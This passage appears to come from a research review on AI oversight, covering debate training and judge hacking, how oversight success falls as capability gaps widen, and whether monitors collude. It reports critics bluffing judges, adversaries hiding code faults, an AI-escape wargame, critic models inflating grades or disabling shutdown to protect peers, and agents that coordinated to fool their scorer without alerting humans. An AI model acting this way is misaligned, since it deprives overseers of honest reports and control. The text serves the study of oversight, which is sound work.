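They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth, from 1 for a judge that is always right, through 0 for one that does no better than chance, to −1 for one that is always wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient multiplies the two counts of correct verdicts, subtracts the product of the two counts of mistakes, and scales the result:

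(63 × 24 − 6 × 7) ÷ √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31) ≈ 0.69

If training then leads the judge to approve all 70 right solutions and 24 of the wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.39, even though the approval rate rises from 69% to 94%. The coefficient also falls when a judge rejects too many right solutions, so it can detect hacking by a critic as well as by a solver.

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's coefficient fell steadily. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge hadn't changed. When the solver trained with a critic, the coefficient took much longer to fall, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

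On problems held back from training, the solver's peak scores were close together, at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when the true answers were its reward. The critic therefore recovered about 45% (2.11 of 4.67 percentage points) of what the solver lost by learning from a judge instead of an answer key.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points, and I agree. A company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so it couldn't count on reaching 72.6%.

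The comparison is limited because it pools only three runs without a critic and four with one, and those four used slightly different rules. Only one run used the true answers. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate (how far each update changes the model) to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's role. Some of the delay in judge hacking could therefore come from slower learning, although that wouldn't obviously explain the higher peak. Training a solver alone at the lower rate would help separate the critic's effect from that of slower learning, but they don't describe such a run.

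They also found that the solver's reward on new problems stayed close to its training reward when a judge gave the rewards, but was much lower when the answer checker did. Learning to convince the judge seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. They suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. That fits what Yue and Vance found with errors that follow a pattern.

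### A still weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. They compared a solver alone, a solver with a critic, and a solver that could reply to its critic.

The weakened judge performed worst against the solver alone and best when the exchange included the reply. With the reply, the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and a critic. The stronger judge had gained nothing from an extra turn. This is one of the more hopeful results for unequal models because it suggests that more argument can partly compensate for a weaker judge.

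However, the arguments weren't good. The critic mostly bluffed, and the solver's replies grew more aggressive. Kenton and colleagues say that the result only tentatively supports longer debates, and that the behaviour in the later turns wasn't what they had hoped for.

### The critic can hack the judge too

The main experiment's success depended on limiting the critic's statement to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The critic has a built-in advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack.

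Kenton and colleagues conclude that with current models and rules, judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Adding an opponent isn't enough to protect the judge, so developers have to experiment to find rules under which neither side can easily overpower it. The researchers could check whether a limit worked by using the true answers to the mathematics problems, but a company training an agent to write maintainable code might not notice that its critic had overpowered the judge.

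A limit strict enough to stop the bluffing could also rule out valid criticisms that take longer to explain. A critic can point out a missing restore test in 50 words, but it may need far more to explain how three harmless-looking changes combine to make a backup unusable.

Instructions could not replace rules in keeping the critic honest. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. A critic given openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way.

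In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, using the true answers, and it learned to do this well. But when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from them. Evidently, a critic can identify a wrong solution and still struggle to convince a weaker judge that it is wrong.

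### Higher accuracy with a worse judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and got a less reassuring result. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve competition problems and criticise solutions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate, and did better with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

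A solver can improve under such a judge as long as the judge still approves correct solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose a judge used to approve 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks cut those figures to 40% and 10%. The judge now rejects most correct solutions, but the solver's average reward is still four times as high for a correct solution as for a wrong one.

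Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results largely to the set-up. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of its problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. Kenton and colleagues think this was meant to give the model room to improve. The DeepMind team used more capable models and harder problems, and updated all of the model's parameters.

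Those differences may matter, but the word limit seems at least as important. Without it, the DeepMind critic also overpowered its judge, so both experiments suggest that unrestricted critics tend to do this. But the solver's accuracy collapsed in one experiment and kept rising in the other. It's too early to say why, because Wells and colleagues presented their results as preliminary and showed runs from a single random starting point.

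### Choosing answers without training

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tried a cheaper substitute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a weaker judge scored them. Choosing the highest-scoring of several solutions imitates some of the pressure of training without changing the model. If 5% of solutions contain a flaw that always earns the top score, the highest-scoring of 20 will be flawed about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64).

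On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone produced judge hacking, in which the chosen solutions received more approval from the judge but were correct less often. On visual puzzles, the same method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so relying on a weak judge doesn't always reduce accuracy. Adding a critic counteracted the hacking on the programming problems, but choosing the most effective critiques gave almost no further benefit.

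That last finding seems to conflict with the DeepMind work, in which early trials with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training the solver alone. This may be because a solver in training has time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, while choosing among 20 solutions gives it less opportunity to exploit them. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility. Its main results come from only 28 questions, and its method can't show whether a model would learn a trick on one question and use it on another.

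### What the models learned from winning

An older experiment gives some idea of how an opponent changes what a model learns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes training versions of Llama-3-8B to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, so its disadvantage was more a lack of information than a lack of ability.

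As the debaters got better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate. By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start. The consultants appeared to quote less and repeated themselves more.

Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, a judge that had played no part in training. The debaters that did best with the first judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

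The opponent's replies seemed to add little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates and 75% of the time when it saw arguments for both sides from consultants that hadn't read each other's work. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. For the backup script, where the question is whether one change is safe, it is less obvious what evidence for the other side would look like unless a critic looks for it.

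### When the verdict isn't a reward

A deployed monitor usually doesn't train the agent it watches. If the monitor gives the backup script a 7, a person may review the script, but the agent's parameters stay the same, so its next script is no better adapted to the monitor. Deployment lacks the feedback that raised the error from 1% to 97% in the training experiments, so those experiments can't predict how often a deployed monitor would be fooled.

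The agent still brings habits from its earlier training. If a company used one model's verdicts to reward the agent and then uses a similar model to monitor it, the agent may already have learned to exploit the monitor's weaknesses, even if nobody intended this. A monitor from another developer might help, since what Arnesen and colleagues' consultants learned only partly carried over to a new judge. But Zhou reports that errors learned in training did transfer, and Yue and Vance found that judges from four developers tended to reject the same right answers. A monitor from another developer could therefore still have the same weaknesses.

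Even without training against the monitor, selection can have some of the same effect. An agent that resubmits its script until one version passes is selecting by the monitor's score, and so are engineers who test several versions of an agent and keep the one with the fewest flags. The results with programming problems suggest that this can be enough to favour convincing work over correct work.

The benefits of a critic carry over less readily to monitoring. In the DeepMind scheme, developers use the critic only to improve the solver and discard it after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton even accept a critic that lies, provided the solver's first answer gets better. A monitor needs advice it can use on each script, and a critic that has learned never to concede would mostly raise false alarms. A monitor also has to be right about the rare bad script, whereas training can work with a judge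 that is often wrong, as long as it favours good work on average.

Findings about intent are even harder to apply to monitoring. Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of intent by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before, probably because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. They call this a relatively mild test. A model can abandon an instruction in a prompt much more easily than an aim it has acquired itself, and a monitor that gives no rewards can't train that aim away.

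Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win. They start training with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and rely on the rewards to keep them from becoming so. A company that already suspects its agent of being misaligned can't assume that starting point. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training models for debate first, then running full debates on some of the models' work after deployment. None of these experiments tested this.

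## How oversight success changes as the gap widens

If a company upgrades its agent but keeps the same monitor for its backup scripts, the gap between the two widens with every upgrade. Most experiments on persuasion and debate compare only a few pairs of models, so they can't show whether oversight would weaken gradually, collapse or hardly change as the gap grows. To find out, Engels and colleagues had up to 14 models compete in four games that imitate oversight, with each model playing both overseer and adversary. They fitted lines relating success in each game to general ability, then used the lines to estimate how often a weak overseer would succeed against a much stronger model, either directly or through a chain of models in between.

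### From ratings to chances

Each game ends in a win for the overseer or the adversary, and Engels and colleagues chose the Elo ratings for each role that best fitted the win rates they observed. The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its own rating, E_G, and the adversary's rating, E_H:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

Two players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer 200 points behind wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10^0.5), or about 24%, of games. At 400 points behind, it wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9%, and at 800 points behind, it wins about 1%.

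The formula also implies that an overseer would need a lead of about 1,600 points to lose only one game in 10,000. Engels and colleagues mention a similar limit, the American standard for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage per year.

These ratings measure skill at one game, though, and a developer with a new agent usually knows only its general ability. To predict how the agent would fare against the monitor, the developer needs to know how general ability translates into skill at the game.

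### Floors, slopes and ceilings

Engels and colleagues expect three stages. A model below some minimum can't play the game at all, and neither can a slightly smarter one, so skill stays at a floor. Above that minimum, skill rises with general ability. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows, and more ability adds nothing. They treat the middle stage as a straight line, which they acknowledge is a simplification. For a model with general rating g, the game rating is:

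- E₁, the floor, if g is no higher than g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, the ceiling, if g is at least g₂

The slope, α, is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure using Chatbot Arena ratings.

The first test of the idea used a game in which two players take turns raising a count by 1, 2, 3 or 4, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages. Once a model had found the winning strategy, being smarter didn't help it any further.

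An oversight game might show only part of this curve over the range of models tested. For each game, Engels and colleagues therefore compared a straight line with versions that had a floor, a ceiling or both. They chose between them using a standard criterion that penalises each extra adjustable number, so they included a floor or ceiling only if it improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

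The slopes can matter more than the size of the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent and its monitor start out evenly matched in some game, and that each new generation adds 300 points to the general ability of both. If the agent's slope is 1 and the monitor's is 0.5, the agent gains 300 points in the game each generation and the monitor gains 150. The monitor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 30% after one generation and 15% after two. If the slopes are swapped, its chance rises to 70% and then 85%. The gap in general ability stays the same in both cases, so a company that tracked only that gap could not tell them apart.

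### Four games, four pairs of slopes

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of a stronger adversary | Effect of a stronger overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | Adversary wins more | Overseer wins more, with a steeper slope |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Almost none | Overseer wins more |
| Code | Say whether a program contains a hidden fault | Adversary wins more, with a steeper slope | Slight gain |
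| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Almost none | Overseer wins more |

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and removes someone each night. Five villagers act as the overseers and try to identify and expel that player through discussion and a vote each day. The slopes might differ with another number of players or more than one Mafia member.

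In the debate game, the judge is the overseer, and the debaters, who argue for opposite answers over three rounds, count as the adversary. On three of four sets of 20 questions, Engels and colleagues found that better judges chose the right answer more often, but better debaters didn't make judges choose the wrong one more often. On the fourth set, the judges' accuracy changed little with either the judge's or the debaters' ability.

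This is less reassuring about persuasion than it sounds. Each result pairs one judging model with one debating model, so when the adversary is stronger, the side with the right answer appears to be stronger too. Supporters of debate would expect that to do little harm. The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent is much stronger than its critic or has no opponent.

The wargame resembles an agent dealing with its monitor in that no opponent argues for the truth. One model plays the AI of a fictional company, with instructions to gain trust and escape, and another plays the monitor. In each of five simulated months, each sends a list of actions to a third model, the narrator, which writes an account of what happened. At the end, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times.

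The flat line for adversaries is hard to interpret because the narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash. A cleverer plan could win only if that model recognised it as cleverer and let it work. Engels and colleagues also found that the adversaries used similar mixes of strategies, which they suggest may be why stronger ones didn't win more. They tried stricter rules to make ability matter more, but these had little effect. The slope is also somewhat uncertain, because Engels and colleagues described the adversaries as improving slowly in an online summary but call their ratings mostly constant in the paper.

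Prompting the models to act as adversaries, rather than training them to, could also have flattened the line. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play the wargame so often that the researchers left it out. If other capable models played below their full ability, their ratings would understate how well they could play. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train the models, but they couldn't train the many that companies keep private.

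In the code game, the adversary tried to hide a fault in a working program, and the overseer judged whether the program looked suspicious. Adversaries gained much more from general ability than overseers did, the opposite of the pattern in debate. But the overseers started with a large advantage, and even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers.

The adversaries' slope was steep because stronger models were better at ordinary programming. They produced working faults more often, but those faults were no more likely to get past the overseer than working faults from weaker models. This improvement has a limit, because a model can't produce a working fault more than 100% of the time. At that limit, the adversaries' line would level off unless still stronger models also became better at deception.

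The researchers also removed all comments from the programs, so the adversary could not explain itself. In the backup case, this would be like showing the monitor the script without the agent's note. The game measures how well a monitor finds faults, but it doesn't test whether a note could change the monitor's verdict.

Debate and the wargame do involve argument, and their flat lines are consistent with the lack of a size effect among mid-range models that exchanged single explanations. But the two experiments may agree only because they used similar models. The strongest player in these games was an early-2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, and no player was a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1, which persuaded best over several rounds in Cheng and You's test.

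### Overseeing in several steps

If an agent is too strong for its monitor, a company might put other models between them. The monitor first checks a model slightly stronger than itself. If that model passes, it is trusted to check a stronger one, and so on up to the agent. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the chances of success at each step to get the overall chance.

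This example uses the paper's formula but is not from the paper. Suppose the agent is 400 points stronger than the monitor in general ability and 100 points ahead in the game, and both slopes are 1.

| Steps | Overseer's lead in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 167 | 72% | 38% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |

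With one step, the monitor is 100 points behind the agent and wins 36% of the time. With two steps, the monitor first oversees a model halfway between itself and the agent. That model is 200 points weaker than the agent in general ability, so with a slope of 1 it is also 200 points weaker as an adversary. The monitor therefore leads it by 100 points and wins 64% of the time. The halfway model then oversees the agent. It is 200 points better than the monitor at overseeing, so it leads the agent by 100 points and also wins 64% of the time. The chance of winning both games is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%.

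A third step makes each game easier, but there are now three games to win, and the total chance of success falls to 38%. Smaller steps can't raise the chance of winning each game above 85%, because an overseer in this example leads by only 300 points even against an adversary of the same general ability. With enough steps, the total chance therefore approaches zero.

Extra steps help here because an overseer beats an equally able adversary more often than not. If equals were instead evenly matched, and the agent were 400 points ahead in both the game and general ability, one step would succeed about 9% of the time and two steps only about 6% (24% of 24%). Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in such cases when both slopes are 1. When the game overwhelmingly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for roughly every 174 points of general gap.

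Intermediate steps also don't help if the first monitor already oversees as well as the task allows, because a smarter replacement can't do better.

The calculation assumes equally spaced steps, but the models a company has may not be equally spaced. In the example, uneven steps make little difference. If the intermediate model is 100 points above the monitor instead of 200, the first game becomes easier (76%) and the second harder (50%), and the overall success rate falls from 41% to 38%. A company with no intermediate model would have to use a single step, with a success rate of 36%.

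### Estimates for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed in the four real games, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates are 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the code game and 9.4% for the wargame. The estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

Elasky and colleagues note that debate has the highest success rate of the four games, but a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random almost never wins the other games. A judge that knew the answers to 3.4% of the questions and guessed the rest would score 51.7%, so debate's judge would do barely better than guessing. The 50% success rate from guessing also explains why the estimate for debate levels off near 50% at larger gaps, while success in the other games can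 keep falling.

The wargame has the lowest estimated oversight success, even though stronger adversaries did barely better than weaker ones. The low estimate must therefore come mostly from weak monitors doing badly against adversaries of any strength. If that held in practice, a company would gain more from replacing its monitor than from choosing a slightly less capable agent. The adversary's strength matters far more in the code game.

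All four figures are extrapolations, because the models' Chatbot Arena ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, a gap of at most 274 points. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches a ceiling. In the code game, adversaries might reach one soon, which would make 10.0% too low. If overseers reached one first, it would be too high. I wouldn't rely on the decimal places or on the order of the three lowest games. The estimates do suggest that widening the gap could leave oversight far less reliable than other dangerous technologies require.

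Even with a much higher success rate, the chance of keeping control would shrink if the company had to repeat the process for every new generation of models. Engels and colleagues calculate how long control would last if each round of nested oversight had the same chance of failing and any failure were permanent. With a hypothetical 10% chance of failure each year, the chance of still being in control would be 59% (0.9^5) after five years and would fall below half during the seventh.

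### When the steps share a weakness

Multiplying the chances assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors accumulate or shrink.

Whether the overseers fail independently could matter a lot in the two-step example. If both had exactly the same strengths and blind spots, they might succeed in the same 64% of cases, and the chain would also succeed in 64%. If they never failed in the same case, the first would fail in 36% and the second in a different 36%, so the chain would succeed in only 28%. Overseeing the whole gap in a single step succeeds 36% of the time, so whether the extra step is worthwhile depends on how much the overseers' failures overlap.

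Even if shared blind spots help nested oversight, as the first possibility might suggest, they make it harder to tell whether the oversight has worked. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a related plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. Developers hope that if the gap stays small at every stage, each generation will be capable enough to do the work the next one requires. But agents with shared weights, training data and training processes tend to make related mistakes. Several reassuring results may then provide little more evidence than one, and a company that treated them as independent would become far too confident.

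Suppose three related models all approve the new backup script because each treats restore tests as unimportant. The company might count three successful checks, although all three repeat the same judgment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen even if none of the models is deceptive. Both plans also depend on the first model being trustworthy, since every later approval relies on it.

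### The limits of a general rating

The fitted lines are only as useful as the measure of general ability they use. Carro and colleagues argue that broad benchmarks are imperfect but cover several abilities at once, including persuasion. They also treat each judge's accuracy before the debate as a more direct measure. A company could similarly test how many bad scripts its monitor catches without the agent's note.

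Such a test might give very different results from a general rating. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether nine models could tell when an assistant had given a user somebody else's data. In the easiest version, the wrong value was obviously of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged only 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. Xu found no sign that more capable monitors did better, although a sample of nine models could reveal only a large effect.

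Telling the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. One instruction can evidently make a monitor much better at its task without changing its general ability. For the backup script, telling the monitor to look for missing restore tests might help more than upgrading the monitor, but only if somebody had thought of that problem in advance.

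The evidence a monitor sees can limit its accuracy. Xu applies a standard mathematical limit to any monitor that reads a single record. Its accuracy, averaged over good and bad cases, can't exceed ½ + ½ × TV. TV measures how different good and bad records look, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they never overlap. If 40% of leaks are visibly wrong and the rest look exactly like correct answers, TV is 0.4 and no monitor can score above 70%. A smarter monitor wouldn't raise that limit, but more evidence could.

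Work on supervising agents also offers a little evidence that smaller models can be good overseers. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models watched agents and could intervene when a run was going wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, effectively tied for first with Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, all the failing runs came from the weaker agents, so the result doesn't show that a small model could supervise a much stronger agent. Neither this experiment nor Xu's included an adversary trying to persuade the monitor.

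A company could avoid general ratings by measuring its own agent and monitor on realistic tasks, and Engels and colleagues recommend trying their framework in such settings. The company would still have to extrapolate to agents it hadn't built yet. Kenton and colleagues warn that their training experiments may not predict what happens when a weak trusted model oversees a much stronger untrusted one, because their judge and stronger model had similar designs and training. The failures with a larger gap may be of a different kind. For example, a monitor that catches most of the faults in a slightly stronger agent's scripts might be unable to follow a much stronger agent's scripts at all, and a line fitted to results from the smaller gap would not predict that.

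## Whether a monitor would collude with the model it watches

A monitor that notices the missing restore test still has to report it, and a colluding monitor would give the script a 2 anyway. There is little direct evidence on whether monitors collude. In the closest experiments, models grade other models that would be shut down if they got a bad grade. Much of the other evidence concerns similar models making similar mistakes, which can look like collusion.

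### Three explanations for one low score

The monitor may miss the problem because it shares the agent's blind spot about restore tests. Or it may notice that the test is gone but judge the script leniently, because the script reads like something the monitor would have written itself. The remaining explanation is that the monitor is colluding with the agent.

A company could tell these explanations apart by varying one factor at a time and checking whether the score changes. The table lists the result to expect under each explanation.

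| Change | Shared blind spot | Leniency | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An author unlike the monitor writes a script with the same fault | Still a 2 | Higher score | Higher score, unless the monitor protects that author too |
| The monitor learns that a high score won't affect the agent | Still a 2 | Still a 2 | Higher score |
| The monitor learns that people will check its verdict | Still a 2 | Little change | Higher score |

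The company could also ask the monitor what the old script did that the new one doesn't, without asking for a score. A monitor that lists the restore test has at least noticed the change. The question has to be open, because mentioning restore tests could alert a monitor that had missed the change. A colluding monitor that suspected a test might behave well throughout, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

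### The price of an honest report

The economic theory of supervisors who take bribes goes back to Jean Tirole's 1986 paper "Hierarchies and bureaucracies". *A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) outlines the theory's three parties. The principal owns the business but lacks the time or knowledge to supervise the agent, who does the work. The supervisor draws a wage and collects information about the agent for the principal. If that information would cost the agent money, the agent may pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

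Honest reporting pays if it is worth at least as much to the supervisor as the largest bribe the agent would offer. Here is a simplified version of that condition, which is not Tirole's own formula:

R + pF ≥ k(1 − p)G

A building inspector, for example, might be able to prove that a contractor left out some steel. The contractor saves G if nobody finds out, and a later audit has probability p of exposing the fault, so the contractor would pay at most (1 − p)G for the inspector's silence. Bribes are hard to hide and spend, so each dollar is worth only k dollars to the inspector. The owner pays the inspector a reward R for proving a fault, and the inspector loses F if the audit reveals that they kept silent.

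Suppose the contractor saves $10,000 and k is 0.6. Without audits, the owner has to offer a reward of at least $6,000. If audits expose one hidden fault in ten, and the inspector loses $20,000 when that happens, the bribe is worth at most 0.6 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $5,400 and the expected penalty is $2,000, so a reward of $3,400 is enough. If one building in twenty has such a fault, the reward costs the owner an average of $170 per building. The owner has to insist on proof, though, because a reward for faults also tempts the inspector to invent them.

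*A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* argues that Tirole's original model mistakenly separates two situations that the supervisor and principal can't tell apart. That objection doesn't affect the condition above, which concerns a supervisor who already has proof.

Several terms have no clear counterpart for AI models. A monitor has no wage and nothing obvious to spend a bribe on, and an agent has little to offer and no way to guarantee payment. The company can threaten to retrain or replace the monitor, but nobody knows whether that threat would deter a model. The audit applies best, because a company can plant bad scripts and run the same monitor on them a thousand times, which no employer can do with a human inspector.

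The theory also assumes that the supervisor doesn't care whether the agent succeeds, so the agent has to bribe it. A monitor that shared the agent's aims would need no bribe, like an inspector who secretly owned the contractor's firm and gained the full $9,000 (0.9 × $10,000) from silence. With the same audits, the owner would have to offer that inspector $7,000 instead of $3,400.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

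Shared aims are hard to measure, but shared mistakes are easier. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two good models agree mostly by both being right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

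Suppose two models each judge 100 scripts and get 80 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 and both wrong on about 4, so they would agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 90, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, and they make the same mistake on 15 scripts, compared with about 4 by chance. On questions with more than two possible answers, the full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

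Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But when the researchers controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen had scored 41% on the multiple-choice test and the Llama 51%.

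Collusion is a poor explanation because these judges had nothing to gain by protecting anyone. Goel and colleagues compare the effect to recruiters who prefer candidates like themselves, which would make it leniency. But shared mistakes could produce the same correlations without favouritism. A judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it right whoever wrote it, and models similar to the judge give that answer more often. One way to isolate leniency would be to count only the wrong answers to questions the judge had answered correctly.

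Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each one with models from other developers in the same band, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. This is further evidence that a monitor from another developer may not be independent. The models date from early 2025 or before. The finding about judges is a correlation. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, researchers would need to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

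### Grading a model that a bad grade would shut down

A model that grades another model might protect it if it knows a low mark will get that model shut down. Potter and colleagues tested this in 2026 with eight models and six scenarios. In some scenarios, a critic model graded a peer model whose results were deliberately bad enough to fail. In others, the critic managed the files on a server that also held the peer's parameters. The critic learned from company records or its own stored notes how well the two had worked together before.

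Some critic models raised the peer's grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or moved the peer's files to safety. Some altered the scores only when they thought nobody was watching, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt never mentioned protecting the peer.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication by other researchers, tested five of the models. Its main text gives 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, though an appendix gives 100. In most scenarios, critics again protected a peer more if the records described good past cooperation. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini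 again, so the model may have changed.

Unlike Goel and colleagues' judges, some of these critics evidently recognized that they were misbehaving, which distinguishes collusion from a blind spot. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, a smaller model classified its reasoning as acknowledging a conflict with its instructions and justifying the breach.

Fortune (2026) quotes two explanations from the researchers. The critics might be generally averse to harming other agents, or they might show "something resembling AI solidarity". To compare these, the replication replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, critics protected the human and the AI about equally, with no significant difference. This favours the first explanation, although the test could have missed a small difference. If the first explanation is right, a monitor's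 beliefs about what will happen after a high score may matter more than whether the agent is another AI.

Training may change how a model protects its peers without reducing how often it does so. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the combined rate of misbehaviour was 16.3% after an early stage of training and 15.1% in the finished model, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A company that counted only open misbehaviour would have thought the problem was shrinking, though these results come from one small model.

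The main weakness of these experiments as evidence about monitoring is that the peer had done poor work but had not sabotaged anything. A model that inflates a peer's score to save it from shutdown wouldn't necessarily hide sabotage. Some Claude models also openly refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, and a company would at least notice a refusal.

### What OpenAI's agents did for each other

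METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case of models helping each other, in the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

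Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to fool the program that scored them. Some risked failing their own task to get information that could help only the others. METR found a few explicit trades, but agents mostly shared what they had without asking for anything back, so the theory of bribes doesn't explain their behavior well. Self-interest still played a large part. In an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group.

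The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

No person asked the agents to cooperate in this way, but they received requests and assignments from one another and may have treated these as instructions. One researcher also noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR did not investigate how much this contributed.

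The incident doesn't show a monitor colluding, because none of these agents had the job of watching another. Staying silent as a participant is different from passing bad work as an inspector. The agents also believed that a model would read their transcripts and look for cheating, and their plan was to deceive it. They don't seem to have expected help from a fellow AI in that role. (OpenAI wasn't actually running such a check.)

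METR's own investigation is closer to a monitor watching copies of itself. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, a minority of which came from other instances of the same model. The analysing model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description of a malicious code change, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

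METR found no specific evidence that either analyst meant to mislead, but couldn't rule that out. The agent's reasoning might have persuaded them, or they might have shared its blind spots. Most of the transcripts came from the other model, so loyalty to copies of themselves can't explain much. Giving the same transcripts to an analyst from another developer would have helped narrow down the cause.

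### Measuring collusion from outside

Work on AI agents that set prices has an advantage over these cases, because economists can calculate what would happen without collusion. If competition would give a price of $10 and a monopolist would charge $16, two sellers who settle at $14 have gone two-thirds of the way to the monopoly price. Economists can measure this without evidence of what the sellers intended.

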